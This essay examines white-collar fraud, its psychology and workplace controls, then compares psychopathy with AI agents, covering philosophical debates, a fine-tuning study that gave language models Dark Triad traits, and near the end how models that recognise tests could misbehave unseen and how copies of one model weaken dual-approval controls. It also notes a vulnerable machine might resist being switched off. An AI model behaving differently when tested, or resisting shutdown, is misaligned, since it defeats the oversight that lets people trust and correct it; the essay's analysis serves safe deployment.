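Ragatz and colleagues recruited applicants to a drug treatment programme that could shorten their sentences by a year, which gave them a reason to exaggerate their problems. The researchers excluded 13 people whose answers looked invalid, including nine of the original 48 purely white-collar offenders. *A Comparison of White-Collar Offenders and Non-White-Collar Offenders on the Psychological Variables*, Ragatz's (2011) dissertation, lists all 226 people and reports that the total PPI-R score helped to distinguish purely white-collar offenders from the non-white-collar group. The score did not help to distinguish them in the published analysis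 of 213 people.

Nearly 90% of the comparison group were drug offenders, so the study shows only that fraudsters were about as coldhearted as imprisoned drug offenders, not whether they were more coldhearted than honest accountants. With 39 people in the smallest group and a strict test of significance, the study would also have missed a real difference of half a standard deviation about half the time.

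Blickle, Schlegel and colleagues (2006) made the more useful comparison with people in similar jobs. For their German study, *Some Personality Correlates of Business White-Collar Crime*, they analysed questionnaires from 76 prisoners who had held senior business positions and 150 working managers. The prisoners' crimes had caused average damage of about $1.9 million.

The prisoners valued pleasure and possessions more (r = 0.21) and had more narcissistic traits (r = 0.20). They also described themselves as more conscientious (r = 0.17), which the researchers had not expected. The researchers measured self-control by asking people whether they would cheat in four imaginary situations. Self-control was significantly related to being in prison only after they adjusted for other differences.

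The full statistical model accounted for 69% of the variation between the groups, but sex and social desirability alone accounted for 44%. Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. A model with only those two variables classified 79% of people correctly, compared with 84% for the full model. The paper reports that social desirability was higher in the prisoners, who may have hoped for early release, but its description of the scoring implies that it was higher in the managers.

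The surprising result on conscientiousness may be because careless people seldom reach posts from which they could steal $1.9 million, and careful people may think they won't get caught. However, *An Investigation of Big Five Personality and Propensity to Commit White-Collar Crime* surveyed 357 Australian accounting students and found that the less conscientious ones were more inclined towards such crimes. These students were only reporting an inclination, though, and had not yet had to earn anyone's trust at work. The result on narcissism is also uncertain, because another study found that 62 white-collar offenders scored lower on it than 121 business professionals.

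Blickle and colleagues left psychopathy out of their study because an earlier study of students had found no link between it and white-collar crime. Their study therefore can't show whether the prisoners felt less guilt than the managers. These two studies give little support to the idea that white-collar offenders are unusually cold, but they aren't good enough to reject it.

### Character or situation

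Stahl and his co-authors put much of the blame on the companies. All six had ineffective governance, flawed incentives and strong pressure to conform among senior managers. The researchers looked at each company before and at the start of the chief executive's term, which helps to answer the objection that a dishonest boss had created the weaknesses himself. This helps less with Ebbers and Tanzi, who had built up their companies from the start. There was also no comparison group of similar companies that avoided scandal, so we can't tell how unusual the weaknesses were. The researchers think weak rules encourage a manipulative boss, who then weakens the rules further.

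Many frauds involve several people, which also counts against explaining them by one person's character. Of the cases ACFE collected, 49% involved at least two people and 31% involved three or more. Psychopathy is rare enough that three colleagues are unlikely to all lack guilt, so many of these groups must have included people with fairly ordinary feelings. One person without guilt could have recruited or frightened the others, but the others' feelings did not stop them from taking part.

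Pressure from the company also seems to matter. Examiners noticed excessive pressure within the organisation in 5% of all cases, but in 16% of those involving falsified company accounts. An executive who expects to lose his job if he misses a target has a motive for fraud that has little to do with coldness.

Circumstances can't fully explain fraud, because when an accounts department has no controls, everyone in it has the same opportunity to steal, but usually only a few do. Character may well explain why those few steal. The best way to test this would be to compare fraudsters with colleagues who had the same access and similar debts. The managers in Blickle's study came from various companies, so he couldn't make this comparison.

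There is currently better evidence for situational causes of fraud than for personality, partly because personality studies have relied on small groups of prisoners. Situational explanations are also more useful to employers, because a company can quickly require a second signature on payments but can't reliably identify which employees feel guilt.

### What a clean record is worth

Employers usually try to judge character by checking a person's past. Criminal history predicts reoffending fairly well among released prisoners, but most people who defraud their employers have no criminal history. In the 2026 survey, 4% of the fraudsters had a previous fraud conviction and 88% had never been charged with fraud.

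About 56% of fraudsters had passed a background check before they were hired, 8% had failed one and got the job anyway, and 36% had never had one. ASIS International (2026) reported that 88% had passed, which is too high because employers had checked only 64% of them.

A fraud conviction can be a warning sign even though only 4% of fraudsters have one. Suppose that 1% of all employees in similar jobs have such a conviction. They would then be about four times as likely as other employees to commit fraud, so an employer would have good reason to be careful. But turning all of them away would prevent only 4% of the frauds. If 2% of all employees would commit fraud, learning that someone has no conviction would lower the estimated chance that they would commit fraud from 2% to 1.94%.

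Fraudsters' records stay clean partly because the organisations they defraud often don't report them. Victims referred 54% of the cases to the police, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction, so only about 39% of the cases ended with a conviction that the next employer could discover. The referral rate had been 69% in the 2008 edition of the survey. Of the organisations that didn't go to the police, 51% thought internal discipline was enough and 35% feared bad publicity. Their silence protects their reputations but puts the fraudster's next employer at risk.

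Some companies ignored warnings in their own files. About 14% of the fraudsters had previously been in trouble with an employer over fraud, and roughly two-thirds of those, or about one in eleven of all the fraudsters, went on to defraud the same employer.

Someone with a clean record also becomes more dangerous as he rises, because each promotion gives him access to more money and authority over more of the people who might question him:

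| | Staff | Managers | Owners and executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 41% | 41% | 16% |
| Median loss | $50,000 | $125,000 | $475,000 |
| Median time before detection | 8 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| Employer dismissed the fraudster | 75% | 68% | 52% |
| Fraudster received no punishment at work | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The typical owner or executive took more than nine times as much as the typical junior employee, stealing about three times as fast and going undetected for about three times as long. Losses also rose with years of service, from $50,000 for people in their first year to $200,000 for those who had stayed more than ten years. Long service may reassure colleagues, but it also gives a person time to learn what goes unchecked.

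These survey figures cover only detected frauds, and small frauds are under-represented because examiners chose their largest case. If cold people are better at hiding what they do, they are under-represented too.

### Controls that work on anyone

Since employers can't identify fraudsters in advance, they need controls that make fraud difficult for everyone. One is to divide duties, so that the person who approves a new supplier can't also pay its invoices. A dishonest manager who invented a supplier to pay himself would then need an accomplice, who might refuse or report him. This control works on Daniel as well as on the bookkeeper with gambling debts, because it doesn't depend on how either would feel afterwards. It fails when the accomplice agrees. Median losses in the survey were $55,000 for one person acting alone and $324,000 for groups of three or more.

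Compulsory holidays are another simple control. Some frauds need constant attention, for example when a clerk steals one customer's payment and covers the gap with the next customer's. If somebody else does the clerk's job for two weeks, they may notice the gap. According to ACFE, the typical loss was $250,000 when the fraudster had refused to take holidays. Only 27% of the victims had compulsory holidays or rotated people between jobs.

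Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Employees provided 55% of the tips, and customers and suppliers provided about a third. People close to a fraudster may notice an odd invoice or a new car long before an auditor does. Yet only 24% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline for tips, compared with 85% of larger ones.

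Training employees to recognise fraud may produce more tips, but ACFE's survey report overstates the effect. It says trained employees were more than twice as likely to give a useful tip, because 71% of employees who gave one had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the organisations trained their employees, so about 67% of the tips should have come from trained people even if training had no effect. Allowing for this, trained workforces produced only about 1.2 times as many tips per case as untrained ones.

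Outside firms audited the accounts of 83% of the victims, but these audits first uncovered no more than 5% of the frauds. Audits are designed mainly to check whether accounts are broadly accurate, so they can miss a theft of $50,000 from a large company. Investors and banks who treat a signed audit as proof of honesty misunderstand its purpose. Audits may still deter some people from committing fraud.

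Surprise audits look more promising. The median loss was $74,000 in organisations that used them and $149,000 in those that didn't, and frauds lasted 8 months instead of 16. A fraudster has time to hide evidence before a scheduled audit, but not before one he doesn't expect. But the survey also found that median losses were half as large in organisations with a code of conduct. A document that few employees read can't plausibly halve losses by itself, so organisations without one are probably worse run in other ways too. The same may be true of organisations that never hold surprise audits.

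These controls are all weakest against the people at the top, who can override them or choose who operates them. When employees reported a fraud without using a hotline, they most often went to their direct supervisor, who may be committing the fraud or may owe their job to the person who is. A company therefore needs a way for employees to reach the board or an outside investigator directly, and complaints about the chief executive should go to someone the chief executive can't dismiss.

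## The comparison between psychopathy and artificial intelligence

Dividing duties works whether or not employees feel guilt, so it may also work on computer programs. Companies now give some tasks to AI agents, programs that choose their own steps towards a goal somebody has set. Many run on language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. A language model can write a fluent apology, but nobody has shown that it feels sorry. Newspapers have called such systems psychopaths, and Nerantzi examines whether the comparison is accurate and what it would mean for the law.

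She begins with Jack Henry Abbott, a convict diagnosed as a psychopath, who published a book of his letters from prison. Abbott wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". A language model also learns about emotions from words, but Abbott had a body and a life outside the books he read.

### Reasoning well without guilt

Nerantzi argues that AI agents and subclinical psychopaths both lack moral emotions and are good at finding the means to their ends. She bases her idea of AI on a standard textbook, which describes an agent that picks whatever action best achieves its assigned goal. Such an agent playing to win at chess will blackmail its opponent if that would work. She compares both AI agents and psychopaths to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and selfish person of economic theory.

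Nerantzi's comparison covers only psychopaths with high Factor 1 scores and mildly raised Factor 2 scores. Daniel is close to this type, but Mark is nothing like her AI agent.

Nerantzi doesn't claim that psychopathy and AI are literally alike. People with psychopathy are conscious and could in principle feel guilt, whereas there is too little evidence that AI systems feel anything. People can also reconsider their goals, while the AI agents she describes only choose how to reach goals that somebody gave them.

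She describes psychopaths with more confidence than the evidence allows. She calls their emotional deficits "empirically proven" and relies partly on Blair's finding about moral rules and conventions, which later studies put in doubt. Her description of AI is also idealised. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it to give the kinds of answers they want. Neither step obviously produces an agent that pursues a single goal at any cost.

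One of Nerantzi's own examples points to a bigger problem, which is that machines can evidently do some things without emotion that people need emotion to do. The neurologist Antonio Damasio's patient Elliott became emotionally numb after a brain tumour and surgery to remove it. He could still reason, but he struggled with trivial decisions such as choosing a doctor's appointment. Nerantzi concludes that people need emotions to make decisions. But a chess program, which on her account has no emotions, can choose a move without difficulty.

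A machine could behave decently without feeling guilt. A person without guilt is dangerous because he still wants money, sex or status and has one less reason to hold back, whereas a machine may have no such wants. It could still do great harm if its goals were bad or its training had gone wrong, but we can't infer that it would from its lack of guilt alone.

### Who is to blame

Nerantzi's main interest is responsibility. Most legal scholars who discuss AI think a machine can't be guilty of a crime, partly because it has no moral emotions. Yet courts regularly convict people who score high on psychopathy, because legal guilt depends on whether a defendant knew what he was doing and could choose, not on whether he cared.

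Nerantzi argues that these positions are hard to combine. If a lack of moral emotions helps to excuse a machine, it should also help to excuse a psychopath, and the insanity defence should perhaps cover him. If it doesn't excuse a psychopath, it can't by itself excuse a machine. She leaves the choice open and thinks it depends on whether criminal convictions should accurately describe a person's blameworthiness or mainly help people to live together.

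But someone can hold Daniel responsible and excuse a machine without being inconsistent, if their reason is that the machine isn't conscious. Nerantzi accepts that such differences could justify treating the two differently. Her argument applies only to people who excuse machines because machines lack guilt or empathy.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, rests her argument on sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. Suppose it stands on a woman's foot and moves when she complains that it hurts. Because the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is really responding to the reason the woman gave. She thinks algorithms are in a similar position, because they can treat people well or badly without understanding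 what harm is.

Véliz uses psychopaths to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to understand morality. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent and still, in her view, fail to appreciate moral reasons. She doesn't consider them full moral agents either, though they can feel pain, so she concludes that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not enough for it.

She also suggests that psychopaths may be "less sentient" than other people, citing a study by Brislin and colleagues that linked callousness to a higher tolerance for pain. That correlation falls well short of establishing her claim, and a boxer, for example, may tolerate a lot of pain and still be kind to his children.

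Some of Véliz's examples are out of date. She wrote in 2021 that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, but people now change a chatbot's answers by typing an argument. She could reply that the program processes the argument without caring about it, but then her case would depend on what happens inside the machine, and outward behaviour would no longer settle the matter.

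Her practical argument has held up better. If people blame the algorithm, those who designed it, bought it or failed to supervise it may escape blame, and others will be more careless. Locking up a robot would punish nobody, but Nerantzi suggests that purely economic penalties might still influence a machine that can't suffer. An agent designed to maximise profit would treat a fine as a cost, much as players in the ultimatum game shared money when a partner could retaliate. But this works only as long as somebody keeps profit as the agent's goal.

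### The appearance of caring

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2009) takes almost the opposite view to Véliz, arguing that how non-humans perform matters morally, rather than their mental states. In 2010 he argued that robots that only follow rules could be dangerous "psychopaths", so designers might need to give them at least the appearance of emotion.

*Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015), a later draft of his, considers the objection that this appearance is a lie. It separates three complaints: that the robot intends to deceive people, that its emotions aren't real, and that it pretends to be a kind of thing it isn't.

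Coeckelbergh answers that a robot without consciousness can't intend anything, and that its designers usually just want it to be easy to use. To the objection that a robot's emotions are unreal, he replies that people happily respond to artificial characters in films and games. He also questions whether human emotions always express a true inner self. He thinks an emotional response should suit the situation, whether or not it is authentic. Still, he advises designers who want people's trust to avoid provoking these complaints for now.

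People respond to the appearance of feeling, and they can feel sorry for a robot without first deciding whether it can suffer. *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots*, a research review, describes the public shock when a cute robot called HitchBOT was destroyed.

Coeckelbergh's three complaints help distinguish a chatbot from a swindler. Daniel intended to deceive the pensioners, and his concern for them was presumably false, but he was the kind of being he appeared to be. A chatbot that tells a lonely widow it cares about her may not intend to deceive her. The company behind it could still harm her by using her attachment to sell her things. Coeckelbergh accepts that a robot's owner may have bad motives, such as wanting to replace human contact in elderly care.

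His view is more convincing about conversation than about trust. If a robot's sympathy comforts someone, it may not matter that the robot feels nothing. But someone who gives an agent access to her savings needs to know what it will do later, and even among prisoners interviewed for parole, a sympathetic manner was a poor guide to later behavior.

### Giving a machine something to lose

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) think the missing feeling matters, and propose to supply it. *Preventing antisocial robots* argues that most work on artificial empathy covers only its cognitive side, such as recognising that a customer is angry, or an outward performance of concern. They think this narrow focus encourages sociopathic behaviour, and that machines need to be artificially vulnerable to have full empathy.

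USC Dornsife, the University of Southern California's college of arts and sciences, adds that human sociopaths at least fear what might happen to them, but that neither pain nor fear of death restrains an AI system. Damasio, one of Christov-Moore's co-authors, has described how engineers might build robots with a sense of personal vulnerability. The idea seems to be that a machine that treats damage to itself as bad could learn to treat damage to others the same way.

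Psychopathy is a reason to doubt this. People who score high on it can be physically hurt and will die, like everyone else. If vulnerability were enough to produce empathy, they should have as much empathy as other people. Brislin's finding about pain suggests a possible reply, that callous people may be less troubled by harm to themselves, but it is little evidence on which to base an engineering programme.

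Vulnerability might have a simpler benefit. A machine with something to lose would respond to penalties, even if it never cared about anyone else. But it would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off. And if it could really suffer, people would have to consider its interests.

### Training models to answer like psychopaths

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested the comparison experimentally in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The Dark Triad is psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. A "model organism" is something like a laboratory mouse that researchers have deliberately given a disease. The researchers gave language models antisocial traits and compared the results with data from people.

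They first recruited 318 adults online, who filled in questionnaires on the three traits and on empathy. The participants also played gambling and strategy games, judged moral dilemmas, and chose whether to lie when lying would gain them money at someone else's expense. Technical problems reduced the number of people with complete results to 277.

A statistical model predicted about 54% of the variation in psychopathy scores from sex, age and two measures of affective empathy: sympathy and affective dissonance. Affective dissonance means reacting to other people's feelings with the wrong emotion, such as pleasure at their pain. Adding data from the games, dilemmas and lies did not improve the prediction. This fits the idea that psychopathy is mainly a lack of feeling, but the empathy and psychopathy scores both came from questionnaires, so the match may partly reflect people describing themselves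 consistently.

Other parts of the human study were weaker. The model for narcissism predicted new participants' scores less accurately than guessing the average would have. Lulla and colleagues also describe affective dissonance as the central link between the three traits, although sympathy ranked first in their network analysis.

In the second study, the researchers fine-tuned seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, giving each finished model extra training on a small set of examples. For the psychopathic version, each example paired a statement from a 64-item psychopathy questionnaire with the extreme answer a psychopath would supposedly give. (OpenAI's usage rules excluded 20 of the statements from its four models.) The Machiavellian version used 36 items. The researchers also trained narcissistic and combined versions, and opposites of all four, which made 56 fine-tuned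 models.

They then gave each version a different Dark Triad questionnaire, the empathy questionnaire and the text-based tasks, five times over. This table compares two of the versions with the original models, and with what random answers would produce:

| | Original | Psychopathic | Machiavellian | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.58 | 3.86 | 3 |
| Machiavellianism (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 3.96 | 4.22 | 3 |
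| Cognitive empathy (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.84 | 3.63 | 3 |
| Freedom from affective dissonance (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 2.89 | 2.39 | 3 |
| Accepted harm with no sufficient benefit | 22% | 50% | 54% | 50% |
| Accepted harm for a greater good | 50% | 71% | 71% | 50% |
| Lied for gain at another's expense | 34% | 51% | 48% | 50% |
| Told the truth to another's benefit | 80% | 67% | 74% | 50% |

The training changed the models' answers well beyond the statements they had learned. In the psychopathic version, cognitive empathy stayed about the same while affective empathy fell, which fits the usual description of psychopathy. Scores on the Dark Triad questionnaire moved the other way in the models trained in the opposite direction, so the training hadn't simply made the models agree with everything.

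Some of the change may be a loss of competence, however. The researchers acknowledge that the fine-tuned models followed instructions less well. Several results in the table, including the rates of lying and of accepting pointless harm, moved towards the 50% that random answers would give. Random answers can't explain the high Machiavellianism scores or the 71% on the other dilemmas, so the models had probably acquired a real tendency, though it may be weaker than it appears. The significance tests also seem to have counted repeated runs of the same model as separate observations, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

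The training didn't produce psychopathy in particular. The psychopathic version scored higher on Machiavellianism than on psychopathy, and the Machiavellian version scored higher on psychopathy than the psychopathic one did. The missing statements may be partly responsible. The models seem to have learned to play a generally nasty character, whichever questionnaire they were trained on.

### What this shows about ordinary models

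The study shows that developers or users can make a language model answer like a psychopath. This does not mean that ordinary language models already do so, and the original models scored low on psychopathy and close to the maximum on both kinds of affective empathy.

The models' high scores are a poor reason to conclude that they are unusually compassionate, because their developers trained them to give the considerate answers that the questionnaire counts. Likewise, a low score after fine-tuning doesn't show that a model has lost any compassion. The study measured how models behave on these tests, which doesn't establish what, if anything, they feel.

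Its more worrying result is that the change took so little training. Lulla and colleagues cite other research in which models trained to write insecure computer code began giving toxic answers on unrelated subjects. They think language models learn antisocial characters from human writing, and that a small amount of training can bring one out. Because psychopathy scores started lowest and rose most, they also speculate that safety training hides these characters without removing them. This is weak evidence, since a score that starts low has more room to rise.

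The models in the study were already some way behind the most capable models of 2026, and newer models could be harder or easier to change in this way. None of the tests involved real money, real victims or a task lasting several days. An agent that accepts harm in a written dilemma might act differently when it can send an email or move funds.

### Differences the comparison hides

People with psychopathy differ from most people but belong to the same species. Daniel needs food and sleep like his victims, and he probably wants money for much the same reasons. People can therefore guess what will tempt him and what he would hate to lose. A language model has no known self-interest of this kind. It may have been trained to pursue a goal that leads it to gain money or avoid being switched off, but that would not be enough reason to assume it has the rest of human selfishness.

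Daniel also has one continuous life, so if he cheats a pensioner in March, he can go to prison for it in November. But a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once and replace them all overnight. It isn't clear which copy a penalty would apply to, or why it would affect the next version.

Machines are much easier to experiment on than people. Lulla and colleagues could train copies of one model in opposite directions and compare the results, an experiment that would be unethical with children. Researchers can also put the same copy through one situation a thousand times, changing a single detail, which is impossible with Daniel because he remembers the last interview.

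The comparison also focuses on Factor 1, which predicts reoffending in people less well than Factor 2. If the human evidence applies to AI, a buyer should care more about whether an agent has exceeded its permissions or hidden mistakes than whether it can feel remorse. It may not apply, since machines have no exact equivalent of Factor 2 traits such as impulsiveness. In that case, the evidence on Factor 1 may not apply either, which would make the comparison a much weaker warning.

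### Whether models feel anything

USC Dornsife says that AI "feels nothing at all". Véliz is a little more cautious. She says she can't prove that algorithms aren't sentient, but she can't prove that rocks aren't either, and she puts the burden of proof on those who think machines feel. She suspects that feeling requires a body, because reactions such as a racing heart or a cold sweat help make human emotions what they are.

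Others see no such barrier in principle. Nerantzi cites the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, who think a robot with emotions is possible but still science fiction. She also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said in 2019 that nobody in the field was working on making AI conscious. But the proposals for vulnerable machines suggest that at least a few people want to give machines something like feelings. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders have argued that an artificial agent can be a moral agent without having a mind. If they are right, it matters less whether machines can have feelings.

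Talking to a language model can't settle whether it has feelings. Language models learn from millions of descriptions of grief and joy, so they can describe these feelings well whether or not they have them. A model's denial isn't better evidence, because developers can train it to deny having feelings. PCL-R raters face a milder version of this problem when a prisoner says he is sorry.

Interpretability research tries to avoid the problem by studying the calculations inside a model. Lulla and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues on "persona vectors", patterns of internal activity associated with particular character traits. Some of these patterns seem to trigger toxic or deceptive answers, so researchers may be able to detect a change in a model's character before it appears in conversation. Lulla and colleagues did not look inside their own models and leave this to later work.

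Such a pattern might work somewhat like an emotion, for example by making threatening language more likely across many conversations, but this wouldn't show that the model experiences anything. Brain scans of psychopathic offenders have a similar limitation, but researchers can at least assume that the person being scanned feels something.

### What a model's record is worth

A model's record of behaviour can be far longer than any prisoner's. If a company gives an agent 3,000 independent test tasks and it misbehaves in none of them, the true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.1% (95% confidence). That is better evidence than most employers have about anyone they hire. But an agent that goes on to do a million tasks could still misbehave in up to 1,000 of them.

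The calculation assumes that the model stays the same. When a developer releases a new version, the old record is still worth reading, because the two versions probably have a lot in common. But Lulla and colleagues changed how models behaved with as few as 36 examples, so a small update could make a long record misleading. The safest course is to repeat the tests after every change and to give the new version limited permissions until it has its own record.

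The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Researchers have found that some language models can often tell the two apart. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks. Of 3,000 tests, it would mistake 300 for ordinary work and misbehave in about three. The company would estimate the rate of misbehaviour at 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would not correct the estimate, but would make the company more confident in it.

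A model may behave differently in tests without scheming, because the tests may look different from real work. For instance, the customers may have invented names, and nothing may go wrong by accident. The company has the same problem whether or not the model is scheming. It can make its tests more realistic by building them from past work, and it can keep checking the agent's work after release, when there is no separate test to recognise.

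Copying also causes problems for the other controls. Dividing duties, for instance, relies on the chance that at least one of two people is honest. If a company uses one copy of a model to request payments and another to approve them, both copies may have the same fault. It would be better to have a different model or a person approve the payments.
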